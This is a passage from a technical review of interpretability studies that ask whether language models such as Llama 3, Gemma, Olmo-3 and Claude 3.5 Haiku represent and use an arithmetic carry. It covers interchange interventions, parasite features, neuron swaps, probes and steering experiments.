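Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's results as at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. Llama's best DAS score, 65%, is higher than doing nothing or copying the answer would give. But it is well below what a carry variable should achieve, and a swap that copies the answer on some pairs and does nothing on others could also reach it. In Llama, the autoencoder features did no better than plain coordinates, although researchers train autoencoders to find more meaningful units.

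On multiple-choice questions, DAS reached between 84% and 100% at the best layer when used to search these two models for the position of the correct option or for the answer letter. So the low scores for the carry are unlikely to come from a general fault in the procedure.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may contain no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form that no rotation can isolate. The difference between the models probably comes from how they split numbers into tokens. The search was fairly light, so its failure is weak evidence that the carry is absent. DAS made one pass through about 30,000 examples, and the benchmark's creators did not tune any of the methods exhaustively. Dalton had no more success using DAS to control carries in another pretrained model, Olmo-3. A model may also be able to add without an explicit carry.

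If the carry has a nonlinear form, a more flexible search could find it. In 2025, the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop invited outside teams to improve on the benchmark's results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that one team entered the causal-variable track with two methods and made significant gains by projecting activations into few dimensions and using nonlinear functions, including multilayer perceptrons. The gains are for the whole track, which also covers multiple-choice questions and facts about cities, so they aren't evidence of a carry in particular.

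*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof, by four of the same researchers, that a search allowed to use any invertible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. A perfect score from such a search would not be evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The nonlinear methods in the shared task are far more restricted, but a higher score from a more flexible map could still come from either a better view of the network or the map itself.

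### A network that has to pass its carries along

A recurrent network that reads a sum column by column from the right is a useful test of these searches, because it almost certainly represents a carry. It processes its input in steps and passes a single vector, its state, from each step to the next, so any information it keeps about earlier columns must be in that state. Llama doesn't have this constraint, because its attention heads can fetch both operands at any layer.

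In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) searched for carries in a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers. The four columns produce four carries, $c_1$ to $c_4$, and $c_4$ is the leading bit of the answer. DAS runs a separate search for each place where a variable might be stored. PLOT instead compares all the variables with all the candidate places at once, by how each affects the output.

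In binary, 5 + 2 = 7 is 0101 + 0010 = 00111, with no carries. Changing $c_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the answer, which flips three bits and gives 01001. Changing $c_3$ from 0 to 1 instead adds 8, which flips one bit and gives 01111. The two carries therefore affect the output differently. Chang and colleagues calculate these changes for many pairs of problems and combine them into a signature for each carry. They then swap each candidate part of the network's activations between the same problems and build its signature from the resulting changes in the output probabilities.

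To match the two sets of signatures they use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one collection of weights onto another. The cost of matching a carry with a part of the network is the squared distance between their signatures. The result is a table of weights that shows how strongly each carry corresponds to each part. For one carry, the procedure keeps the $K$ parts with the largest weights, rescales the weights $\pi_j$ so that they add up to 1, and changes the activation vector to

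$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_{j} \pi_j\, W_j \left( s_j(\text{source}) - s_j(\text{base}) \right)$$

Here $s_j$ is the value of part $j$ on a given problem, $W_j$ converts a change in that value into a change in the full vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. Chang and colleagues choose $K$ and $\lambda$ on one set of pairs and measure accuracy on another. They can also run the matching in two stages, first finding promising regions and then searching within them.

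On the addition network, the matching gave accurate control of the carries without gradient descent. Principal components worked better than raw coordinates, and two stages were faster and more accurate than one. When Chang and colleagues used the matching to choose where DAS searched, DAS was as accurate as a full search and took less than a third of the time.

This success suggests that interchange methods can find a carry when the network has one and the right location is among the candidates. It is weak evidence about Llama, which is much larger and doesn't have to store a carry. Chang and colleagues also caution that high accuracy supports a match only on the pairs tested and doesn't prove that the network runs the whole algorithm. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the formula can also push activations further than the source problem would.

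### How a map can manufacture a carry

Sutter and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which applies even to searches with simple linear maps. A swap can pass the test on every pair although the network never uses the variable in question. They call the result a parasite feature. It combines two directions in the activation vector:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs. For a carry, there is a threshold $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ such that every sum with a carry lies above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ along this direction and every other sum lies below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$.
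- A steering direction controls the output. Once an activation moves beyond a threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ along it, the output changes in a predictable way, and beyond $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$ it changes in the opposite way.

A real carry variable must differ between sums with and without a carry, and that difference must change the answer. In a parasite feature, one direction differs with the carry and another changes the answer, but the two are unrelated in the network and are connected only by the map that the experimenter trained.

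A toy network with two activations, $d$ and $a$, shows how this can happen. $d$ is 1 if the units carry and −1 if they don't, but no later layer uses it. $a$ is 0 on every sum, but if an intervention pushed it above 1.5, later layers would add 10 to the answer, and if one pushed it below −1.5, they would subtract 10. The network gets its answers in some other way, perhaps from a memorised table.

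When an experimenter swaps one coordinate under an invertible linear map, the swap always takes the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} \rangle\, w$$

The swap measures how far the source and the base differ along $r$ and then moves the base by that amount along $w$. The map determines both vectors, and the only constraint on them is that $\langle r, w \rangle = 1$. The choice $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$ is therefore allowed. Let the base be 17 + 25 = 42, which carries and has activations (1, 0). The source, 30 + 47 = 77, doesn't carry and has (−1, 0). They differ by −2 along $r$, so

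$$h_{\text{new}} = (1, 0) - 2\,(1, 1) = (-1, -2)$$

Now $a$ is −2, which is below −1.5, and the network outputs 32. In the other direction, the swap takes 30 + 47 to (1, 2) and the answer rises from 77 to 87. If both sums carry, or neither does, the difference is 0 and the swap changes nothing. The swap gives the predicted answer every time, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Yet $d$ has no effect on anything, and $a$ doesn't respond to carries.

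Ordinary DAS is safer here because a rotation forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same vector. In the toy network, the best such direction is halfway between $d$ and $a$, and it moves $a$ by only 1, which is not enough to cross the threshold of 1.5. A general linear map can make $w$ arbitrarily long in the direction of $a$, and so turn a small difference into a large change along $a$.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two directions are not parallel and

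$$2\,g\,\delta_{\text{disc}} > v\,(m + \delta_{\text{steer}})$$

Here $g$ is the smallest gap between a normal activation and a steering threshold, $v$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two sums of the same kind, and $m$ is the furthest that any normal activation lies along the steering direction. The condition is needed because the map amplifies every difference it picks up, including those between two sums that both carry. The push must be strong enough to change the answer when the carries differ, but too weak to change it when they agree. The condition can hold even if the network does not connect the two directions.

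Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify, so the two groups of inputs must already be far apart compared with the push needed along the steering direction ($\delta_{\text{disc}} > m + \delta_{\text{steer}}$). Variation within each group must also be small enough.

To show that this happens in real language models, Sutter and colleagues chose a rule that no competent model should follow, in which a subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. They trained a map to make "The man next to the counter" continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". In Pythia-1B, a small language model, such a map worked on held-out sentences. A rotation worked less well there, but in GPT-2 Medium it did about as well as the more flexible map. At the best layer, either one made the intended verb form roughly twelve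 times as likely relative to the other form. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations found parasite features in that model.

### The carry that was not there in Llama

For addition, they returned to Llama-3.1 8B and the benchmark's data. The model answered 99.1% of two-digit sums correctly. They trained swaps at the last token of the prompt on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. Training made 20 passes through the data, compared with one in the benchmark's own DAS run. A typical test has 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source. The base carries and the source doesn't, so a successful swap should lower the answer to 81. Copying the source's answer, the shortcut that had misled the earlier search, would give 29 and fail the test.

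They compared two classes of map. One was an ordinary rotation with a single swapped dimension. The other rotated the whole vector, then applied an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and the swap replaced one of those two. Rotations alone could not reliably control the carry. The extended map, a very small addition to DAS, controlled it with high accuracy across layers and worked best at layer 20.

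This would count as finding the carry by the benchmark's standard. Sutter and colleagues tested it further, and three of their tests point to a parasite feature.

In one test, they moved the activations of randomly chosen sums to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal.

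The toy network shows the same pattern. A linear map with coordinates $d$ and $a - d$ gives the $r$ and $w$ used above. Sums that carry lie at (1, −1) and the others at (−1, 1). Swapping only the first coordinate moves a sum to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where no normal sum lies, and the answer changes. Replacing both coordinates would move the sum to where the source normally lies, and the answer would stay the same. The swap therefore changes the answer only because it leaves the second coordinate unchanged. If the plane held a carry that Llama uses, moving a sum without a carry to where carrying sums lie should add 10 to its answer.

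For comparison, Sutter and colleagues drew the same map for a feature that Pythia-1B should have, subject-verb number agreement. Singular and plural sentences each lay inside the regions that produce the matching verb form. This class of map therefore does not always produce the odd pattern seen in the addition model.

In the next test, ablating the two-dimensional plane at layer 20 reduced Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The model can evidently add almost perfectly without the supposed carry plane. Sutter and colleagues point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the ablation alone doesn't prove that the plane is unused.

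In the last test, they kept the same pairs and the same layer but trained the map to change the answer by a number other than 10 whenever the carries differ. With a shift of 3, for example, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 88. No method of addition has a carry worth 3 in the final answer. Still, for every shift from 1 to 9, the swap produced the required answer at least 96.6% of the time.

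This undermines the original result, because a search that works equally well with an impossible carry can't provide evidence for a possible one. But it doesn't by itself show that the shift of 10 was spurious, because a network with a real carry would also have a direction that separates carrying sums from the rest, and a flexible map could connect that direction to a shift of 3 as well. The map of the plane is better evidence, since it shows what happens where Llama's activations normally lie.

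Sutter and colleagues stress that a parasite feature doesn't rule out a real one, and that Llama may still represent the carry in a nonlinear form. But they have shown that this particular success isn't evidence that it does.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The disagreement about such results began with other tasks. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described what they called interpretability illusions, which also combine two directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the null space of the later layers, so changes along it don't affect the output. The other is dormant, which means that activations along it don't vary with the inputs, but changing them would change the output. Swapping activations along a direction between the two uses the inputs' difference along the first to change the activation along the dormant one, as in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues argued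 that such a swap gives a false account of the model because it relies on the null space.

Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space is not a fault in itself, because a genuine representation of a variable can lie partly in the null space of a later layer. (Atticus Geiger was an author on both sides of the exchange.) Suppose a network places sums with a carry at (1, 1) and all others at (−1, −1), and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. The direction that separates the two groups then lies partly in the null space. Swapping along it still gives the next layer exactly the values it normally receives, so the result is not an illusion.

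The reply convincingly rules out a simple test that would reject any swap with a component in the null space. But it doesn't work for the toy network, where the coordinate that changes the answer is 0 on all sums until someone intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues take a position between the two. They treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features, but attribute the problem to the two directions being causally unrelated in the model. The model may use the discriminative direction in other tasks, and the steering direction may be active on some ordinary inputs. A swap can therefore produce an activation that the model normally produces on other inputs, and a check for abnormal activations could miss the problem.

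The weak point of this position is the phrase "causally unrelated", which they use informally. They say two directions should usually qualify if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the model responds to the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but a carry and an increase of 10 don't, because any account of column addition links them. For the carry, the claim of parasitism therefore depends on the experiments with Llama and can't be settled by definition.

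### Telling a real carry from a spurious one

The first step is to choose the pairs of problems, since this takes no compute. The pairs should distinguish transferring the carry from copying the source's answer. For example, if the base problem is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, transferring only the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, while copying the source's answer would give 29. A source with the same carry but different digits, such as 38 + 15, should leave the answer at 91.

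None of these pairs would expose a parasite feature, which is constructed to respond only to the carry. The control with impossible shifts is more useful here. An experimenter who finds a swap for ±10 should train the same class of map to produce ±3, using the same pairs and training time. If ±10 works and ±3 doesn't, the network must treat the two differently. If both work, the map is too flexible for its accuracy to be evidence of a carry variable.

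A more direct check is to examine the network before any intervention. If the carry is real, the part of the activation that changes the answer must already differ between sums with and without a carry, and by about as much as the swap moves it. The toy network fails this check because $a$ is always 0. The check would also catch an intervention that depends on a large multiplier, such as PLOT's $\lambda$. An experimenter who has found a candidate plane can also replace all of it instead of a single coordinate. This should still transfer a real carry stored in the plane, but the toy network's parasite feature disappears.

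Ablation is most informative when the experimenter records the kind of error. When Kruthoff removed the carry neurons, digits came out exactly one too low, and only where a carry was due. The equivalent in Llama would be answers that are 10 too low on sums that carry, like 27 + 64, and correct on sums that don't, like 18 + 11. A drop of 0.3 percentage points leaves few errors to examine, and if the model has a second copy of the carry, removing one copy might cause no errors.

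## Editing a single result digit in pretrained models

Besides searching for the carry itself, researchers can change one digit of the answer and see whether the digit next to it also changes. If the new units digit comes from a column that sums to 10 or more, a model that carries from the units to the tens should also raise the tens digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama 3 8B after finding groups of neurons that control single result digits.

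They had reason to expect such groups. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations*, Levy and Geva (2025) found that language models represent a number with a separate circular pattern for each decimal digit rather than by its overall value. Llama 3 reads 347 as a single token, so if it handles the three digits separately, tokenization can't be the reason.

### Selecting neurons for each column

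Baeumel and colleagues studied four models without instruction tuning. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B write a three-digit number as one token, while Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. The selection used 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers, each preceded by one solved example, and none had a carry. Each model answered at least 98.5% of them correctly.

For each neuron in the MLP layers, the researchers calculated how well its activation distinguishes the digit pairs in a given column. Their measure is the Fisher score:

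$$F = \frac{\sum_p N_p\,(\mu_p - \mu)^2}{\sum_p N_p\,\sigma_p^2}$$

The index $p$ runs over the pairs of digits that can occur in the column, such as 7 and 1, and $N_p$ is the number of sums with that pair. The neuron's activation has mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$ over those sums, and mean $\mu$ over all sums. A neuron scores high for the units column if it responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all have 7 + 1 in the units, and differently to sums with other units digits. Neurons that score above a threshold for a column form that column's group.

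The search started at the layer where attention heads bring the operands to the last token, because the operands aren't available there in earlier layers. In Llama 3 8B, the second operand arrives at layer 15 and the first at layer 16.

On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B belong to one of the groups. The overlap between groups is below 2% at thresholds of 0.7 or more, but this figure doesn't cover the thresholds that worked best for the units (0.6) and the tens (0.5).

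A high score also doesn't show what the neuron responds to. Because the score treats 7 + 1, 1 + 7 and 5 + 3 as different cases, a neuron can score highly by responding to an operand's digit, the column sum or the result digit. Baeumel and colleagues found several types among the highest-scoring neurons. In the units group, one neuron responds when the second operand ends in 2, another when the result ends in 6, and a third when the result is even.

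### Swapping one group at a time

The researchers next ran an interchange intervention on 200 pairs of sums, again without carries. The two sums in each pair share one operand and differ in every digit of the other. For example, the base is 123 + 456 = 579 and the source is 123 + 562 = 685. Swapping in the source's activations for only the units neurons should change the answer to 575. Swapping only the tens neurons should give 589, and swapping only the hundreds neurons should give 679.

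The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted number when the second operand differed.

| Model | Layers | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15–24 | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39–56 | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17–30 | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Results were similar when the first operand differed. In subtraction, the rates across both kinds of pairs ranged from 3.5% for the tens in Llama 3 70B to 64% for the units in OLMo. These rates use the threshold that worked best for each group, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

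The swaps are more selective than reliable. Swapping the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the predicted answer from 0.23% to 45.79% on average. The answer with both the hundreds and tens digits from the source gained 5 percentage points, and every other mixture of source and base digits gained less than 1. The units swap was less selective. The predicted answer gained 31 points, but the answer with both the tens and units digits from the source gained 11.

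The units swap in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 points, but all the other combinations of the two sums' digits gained only 49 points in total. The remaining 30 points must have gone to outputs with at least one digit that neither sum's answer has in that place. Baeumel and colleagues don't list these outputs, which matter for carrying because an answer whose tens digit had wrongly gone up by one would usually be among them.

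### 572 or 582

The carry test uses the same method on Llama 3 8B. The base is 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and the source is 347 + 415 = 762, where the units sum to 12. Swapping the units neurons should replace the 8 with a 2. The model answers 572 if the swap changes only that digit, and 582 if it also transfers the carry.

A second version swaps the tens neurons. The source is now 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens sum to 12, so the answer should be 528 without the carry and 628 with it. Each version used 200 pairs.

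In both versions, the answer without the carry (572) gained the most probability, and the answer with the carry (582) gained much less. Baeumel and colleagues show these gains only in charts, without stating rates in the text, so the result is a ranking. They infer that separate mechanisms probably determine the carry and that the digit groups don't contain it.

The ranking is evidence against one simple design, in which the tens column gets its carry from the output of the units neurons. In such a model, a swap that changes the units digit should usually change the tens digit too.

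This result is much weaker evidence about where the carry is, because every sum used to choose the neurons had a carry of 0 in every column. A neuron that activates only when the units digits sum to 10 or more would have stayed inactive on these sums, so it could not have earned a high score. The method would have missed such neurons even if they were in the same layers as the units group.

By the time of the swap, attention has brought information about the base's numbers, 347 and 231, to the last token, so any neuron outside the units group can still use the 7 and the 1, which don't carry. The model would then answer 572 even if it followed the schoolbook rule exactly, as long as different neurons computed the digit and the carry in parallel, which may be all that "separate mechanisms" means.

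To support the inference directly, someone would have to find the other mechanism. The same procedure could look for it by scoring neurons on the carry into the tens, using sums where that carry varies. Swapping only the neurons it finds should turn 578 into 588, and swapping them together with the units neurons should give 582. Reversing the published test would also help. With 347 + 415 = 762 as the base and 347 + 231 = 578 as the source, swapping the units neurons would give 768 if the base's carry remains and 758 if it disappears.

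Gemma shows a hint of such a mechanism. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, no neurons qualify for a units group, and the hundreds group takes up 70 to 90% of each layer. A large tens group exists only in layers 28 to 31. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this group may determine whether a carry affects the hundreds digit, which would fit the one-column lookahead they proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation*. But they swapped only the hundreds group in Gemma. That swap moved 87 to 92 points of probability to the source's digit, a result they call somewhat trivial because the group contains most of the neurons.

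### When the last token takes over

The swaps all took place at the last token, so it matters how much of the sum the model has worked out before information reaches that token. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) examined this in Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "Calculate: 347+231 = " with sums between 200 and 999. The model answers about 99% of these correctly, in a single token.

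In one test, Yan swapped the entire residual stream between two problems, either at the last token or at all earlier tokens. Up to layer 16, swapping the earlier tokens made the model give the other problem's answer about 99% of the time, and swapping the last token never did. From layer 17 onwards, swapping the last token always produced the other problem's answer, and swapping the earlier tokens almost never did.

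In another test, Yan zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy fell to about 0% when the zeroing started at layer 17, but stayed at 99.9% or higher when it started at layer 18. On these figures, layer 17 is the last layer whose attention the model needs, although Yan puts the boundary at layer 16 in some places and layer 17 in others. Layer 17 is close to the layers where Baeumel and colleagues saw the operands arrive.

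After the boundary, the MLPs have to finish the sum using only the information already at the last token. The model could therefore compute a carry at an earlier token and use attention to move it to the last token, or move the operands there and compute the carry in the later MLPs. Yan doesn't establish which of these happens and says the study does not fully explain how earlier layers compute carries.

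### Column sums or finished digits

Yan then looked for directions in the last token's residual stream that correspond to particular values. The direction for "the units sum to 12" is the average activation over problems where this is true, minus the average over problems where it isn't. Yan calculated these directions separately for each context, which is the last digit of the tens column's sum before any carry is added. In 347 + 231, the units sum is 8 and the context is 7.

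The direction for a given units sum depends on the context, and increasingly so in later layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Between contexts, it averaged 0.94 at layer 17 but only 0.41 at layer 28. Yan then fitted a rotation for each pair of contexts, using all the values from 0 to 18 together. If the rows of $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ hold the directions from the two contexts, written in a small number of coordinates, the rotation is

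$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \left\| \Phi_1 R - \Phi_2 \right\|_F$$

After this rotation, the similarity was at least 0.99 at every layer from 17 to 28. A rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors, so this close fit means the directions for different sums are arranged in nearly the same way in every context.

To test whether the model uses such directions, Yan edited the answers. Changing 423 to 453 means replacing a tens digit of 2 with a 5, so the edit subtracts the direction for 2 and adds the direction for 5, both learned from sums with a hundreds digit of 4:

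$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \beta\,u_{2} + \alpha\,u_{5}$$

Yan chose the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small set of edits and then kept them fixed. An edit succeeded only if the model answered exactly 453.

Directions learned in the right context worked. Directions from another context, such as sums with a hundreds digit of 7, mostly failed when Yan used them unchanged, and they failed more often for larger changes to the digit. After the fitted rotation, they worked almost as well as directions from the right context. Neither a random rotation nor one fitted for the wrong context restored them, so success depends on the particular rotation. Yan plots these rates as curves but does not give the numbers. Directions learned from one wording of the question also worked well on two of three other wordings, but much less well on the third.

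The similarity figures are for column sums, which exclude the carry. The edits change finished digits, which include it, so these experiments give causal evidence only for the finished digits.

The 19 separate directions don't show that the model also keeps the column sum. Yan compared sums within a fixed context, where a last token that held only the finished answer would still have a different direction for each column sum. For example, 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 both give a units digit of 2 but have different directions. With a context of 7, a units sum of 12 always gives an answer ending in 82 and a units sum of 2 always gives one ending in 72, so the tens digit could account for the difference.

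Comparing sums with the same answer would better show whether a layer holds the column sums or only the finished digits. Both 347 + 235 and 351 + 231 make 582, but only the first has a carry. If no probe could tell such sums apart at a given layer, that layer would hold only the finished digits. A probe that succeeded might be detecting the column sums or just leftover information about the operands.

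The edits don't test carrying either. No carry or borrow can occur in the targets, although Yan says they allow for both. Each target is the original answer plus the difference between the new digit and the old one, multiplied by that digit's place value. Changing the 2 in 423 to a 5, for example, adds 30 and gives 453. Every successful edit therefore changes only the edited digit, as in the 572 example.

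### Adding by approximate size and last digit

A model can also get the tens digit right without a carry variable. Baeumel and colleagues mention an account of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which one pathway estimates the size of the result while another computes its last digit.

For 36 + 59, the size pathway combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other pathway uses only the last digits of the operands. It has features (learned units like those of a sparse autoencoder) that respond when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these promote answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

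In column addition, the tens digits sum to 8 and the carry raises this to 9. Here, no part of the model has to detect that 6 + 9 is at least 10. The estimate rules out 85, as would any estimate with an error smaller than 5. The estimate still needs rough information about the units, because the tens digits alone place the total anywhere from 80 to 98, a range that includes both 85 and 95.

Interventions on the model support the division into two pathways, but not a simple rule for combining them. Suppressing the features for an operand ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9, and left the size pathway mostly intact. But the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, so the model must have had a more precise estimate than "near 92", and it has other features of intermediate precision. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest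 92. When asked how it had reached 95, the model output a description of the schoolbook method, including the carried 1, even though the same features had been active while it computed the answer.

A probe would probably find a carry in such a model, because the estimate, the last digit and the operands' tens digits together determine the carry. A swap would give a different result. Suppose the base is 36 + 59 = 95 and the sources have no carry. The table assumes that the model's estimates are good and that, among numbers with the right last digit, it always picks the one closest to its estimate.

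| Source | Prediction if a carry moves | If the last digit moves | If the approximate size moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 + 41 = 63 | 85 | 93 | 65 |
| 41 + 42 = 83 | 85 | 93 | 85 |

With the first source, neither pathway gives the 85 that a carry swap should produce, so the experimenter would correctly conclude that neither is a carry variable. With the second, moving the size gives 85, so the size looks like a carry. This happens whenever the source's total is about 10 below the base's. The benchmark's carry-changing pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, meet this condition, so a model like this would also show the benchmark's pattern of apparent success on those pairs and failure on random ones.

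The 572 test gives some evidence on whether Llama adds this way. If a swap changed the last digit to 2 but left an accurate estimate near 578, the closest number ending in 2 would be 582, so the tens digit would rise although no carry had moved. With a base of 575 and a new last digit of 1, the closest number would be 571, and the tens digit would stay the same. These two outcomes should be equally common if the pairs cover the possible digits evenly. Baeumel and colleagues found that the unchanged tens digit was clearly favoured, which counts against this method in Llama 3 8B, provided that the units neurons hold no information about size.

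Their sums without carries could provide a sharper test. If the base's answer is 571 and the source's ends in 9, a model that treats the digits independently would answer 579, while a model that chooses the closest number to 571 ending in 9 would answer 569. In the units swap, 569 would be among the unlisted outputs, which together received 30 points of probability. Sorting those outputs by the distance between the old and new digits would show whether the model tends to choose the closest number.

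## Carries that can be read but not controlled in Olmo-3

Linear probes can recover carries from Llama 3's activations. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 347+231 = ". For each column, Yan used 1,000 three-digit sums, half of which carried in that column, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy started to rise around layer 14 and came close to 100% by layer 19 in all three columns.

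Probes for the sum improved at about the same depth, but probes for its individual digits became highly accurate only after layer 28. Yan also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The correct answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 (Yan's analysis gives 28).

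Yan concludes that the model computes carries and sums first and digits later, but this order is less secure than it looks. The sum probes classified ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit, so they tested for much the same information as the units-digit probe that succeeded nine layers later. The sum probes also had 400 examples per possible answer, while the digit probes had about 100 per digit, which may explain part of the gap.

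Yan acknowledges that none of this shows that the model uses the carries. Even a linear probe can work out a carry that the network never computed. With two operands, the units carry if $n_{1,0} + n_{2,0} - 9.5$ is positive, and the tens carry if

$$10\,(n_{1,1} + n_{2,1}) + (n_{1,0} + n_{2,0}) - 99.5$$

is positive. Both expressions are weighted sums of digits, which is exactly what a linear probe calculates. If the activations hold the operands' digits in linear form, a probe can find every carry. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the operands reach the last token of Llama 3 8B at layers 15 and 16, shortly before the carry probes reach their peak.

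### Weaker probes in Olmo-3

Dalton tested whether changing such readable carries also changes the answer. The study is a single-author preprint on one model family, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and compares versions published at three stages of training. The SFT version was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The DPO version was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). The Full version was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Among the responses that ended within 2,048 tokens, all three versions were right on at least 97% of two-digit sums, but on only 60 to 73% of six-digit sums.

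Dalton trained linear probes on SFT and Full to predict the carry-in, the outgoing carry and the result digit, with a separate probe for each column and each of the 32 layers. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over columns and layers. The baseline is the accuracy from always guessing the most common value.

| Quantity | Token | Baseline | SFT | Full |
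|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-in | End of the prompt | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Carry-in | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Carry-in | Digits of the answer | 57.0 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| Outgoing carry | End of the prompt | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Outgoing carry | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 54.8 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| Outgoing carry | Digits of the answer | 54.8 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
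| Result digit | End of the prompt | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| Result digit | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 25.2 | 19.4 | 20.6 |

The carry probes beat the baseline by 14 to 18 points at the end of the prompt, but barely beat it two-thirds of the way through the reasoning. The result-digit probes never beat the baseline.

These results are much weaker than Yan's, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Yan had 800 training sums for each column, while Dalton had at most 192, and only 17 for the leading columns of six-digit sums in Full. Yan's prompt also requires the answer immediately after its last token, while Dalton's is followed by an explanation, so Olmo doesn't need the carries yet.

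Accuracy also changed little from layer to layer. If the network computed a carry at a particular layer, the probes should improve there, as they did in Llama. Flat accuracy would fit better with probes that pick up a rough property of the operands, such as whether their digits are large.

### Pairs in which one digit should change

To test control, Dalton uses pairs of problems in which reversing a carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, the base could be 1423 + 2234 = 3657, with no carry into the tens, and the source 5218 + 3169 = 8387, with a carry of 1. Moving only the carry from the source to the base should change the base's answer to 3667. Both original answers end in 7, so the digit the model has just written is the same in both problems.

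The simplest intervention uses the probe for the carry-in. Let $u$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the average positions along it of sums without and with a carry. If the true carry is $c$, Dalton moves the activation $h$ to the average position of the opposite case:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \left(\mu_{1-c} - \langle h, u \rangle\right) u$$

Dalton did this at one token and one layer at a time, on 73 sums that both versions had solved, and also pushed the activations equally far in three random directions at right angles to $u$. Relative to these controls, pushing along the carry direction $u$ changed the log-odds of the predicted answer against the original by 0.004 in SFT and −0.002 in Full. Neither value is distinguishable from zero, and a change of 0.004 shifts the odds by about 0.4%.

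This failure is hardly surprising at two of the three tokens tested. The probe barely worked at the token two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, and by the last token of the reasoning, the model has normally written out the digits of the result and no longer needs the carry.

Even a perfect probe may not provide a way to control the output. In a company preprint, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Gemma 2 2B answers questions about invented places and people. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented from real names perfectly. But when the researchers pushed activations along the difference between the two groups' averages, the model refused less often and made up more answers. A second direction, nearly at right angles to the first, separated the groups about as well. When many directions separate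 two groups, a probe can easily learn one that has little influence on the output.

### Swapping a subspace and swapping whole vectors

A carry may take up more than one direction, so Dalton also used Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that learns how many dimensions to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues developed it for large language models in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). Each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its value comes from the source. Training gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so each coordinate eventually comes from either the base or the source.

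In this experiment, the model receives the start of a worked solution, which works leftward from the units. For the base above, this text would include a line such as "Units: 3 + 4 + carry 0 = 7; write 7 and carry 0." After the swap, the model should continue as if the carry had been 1.

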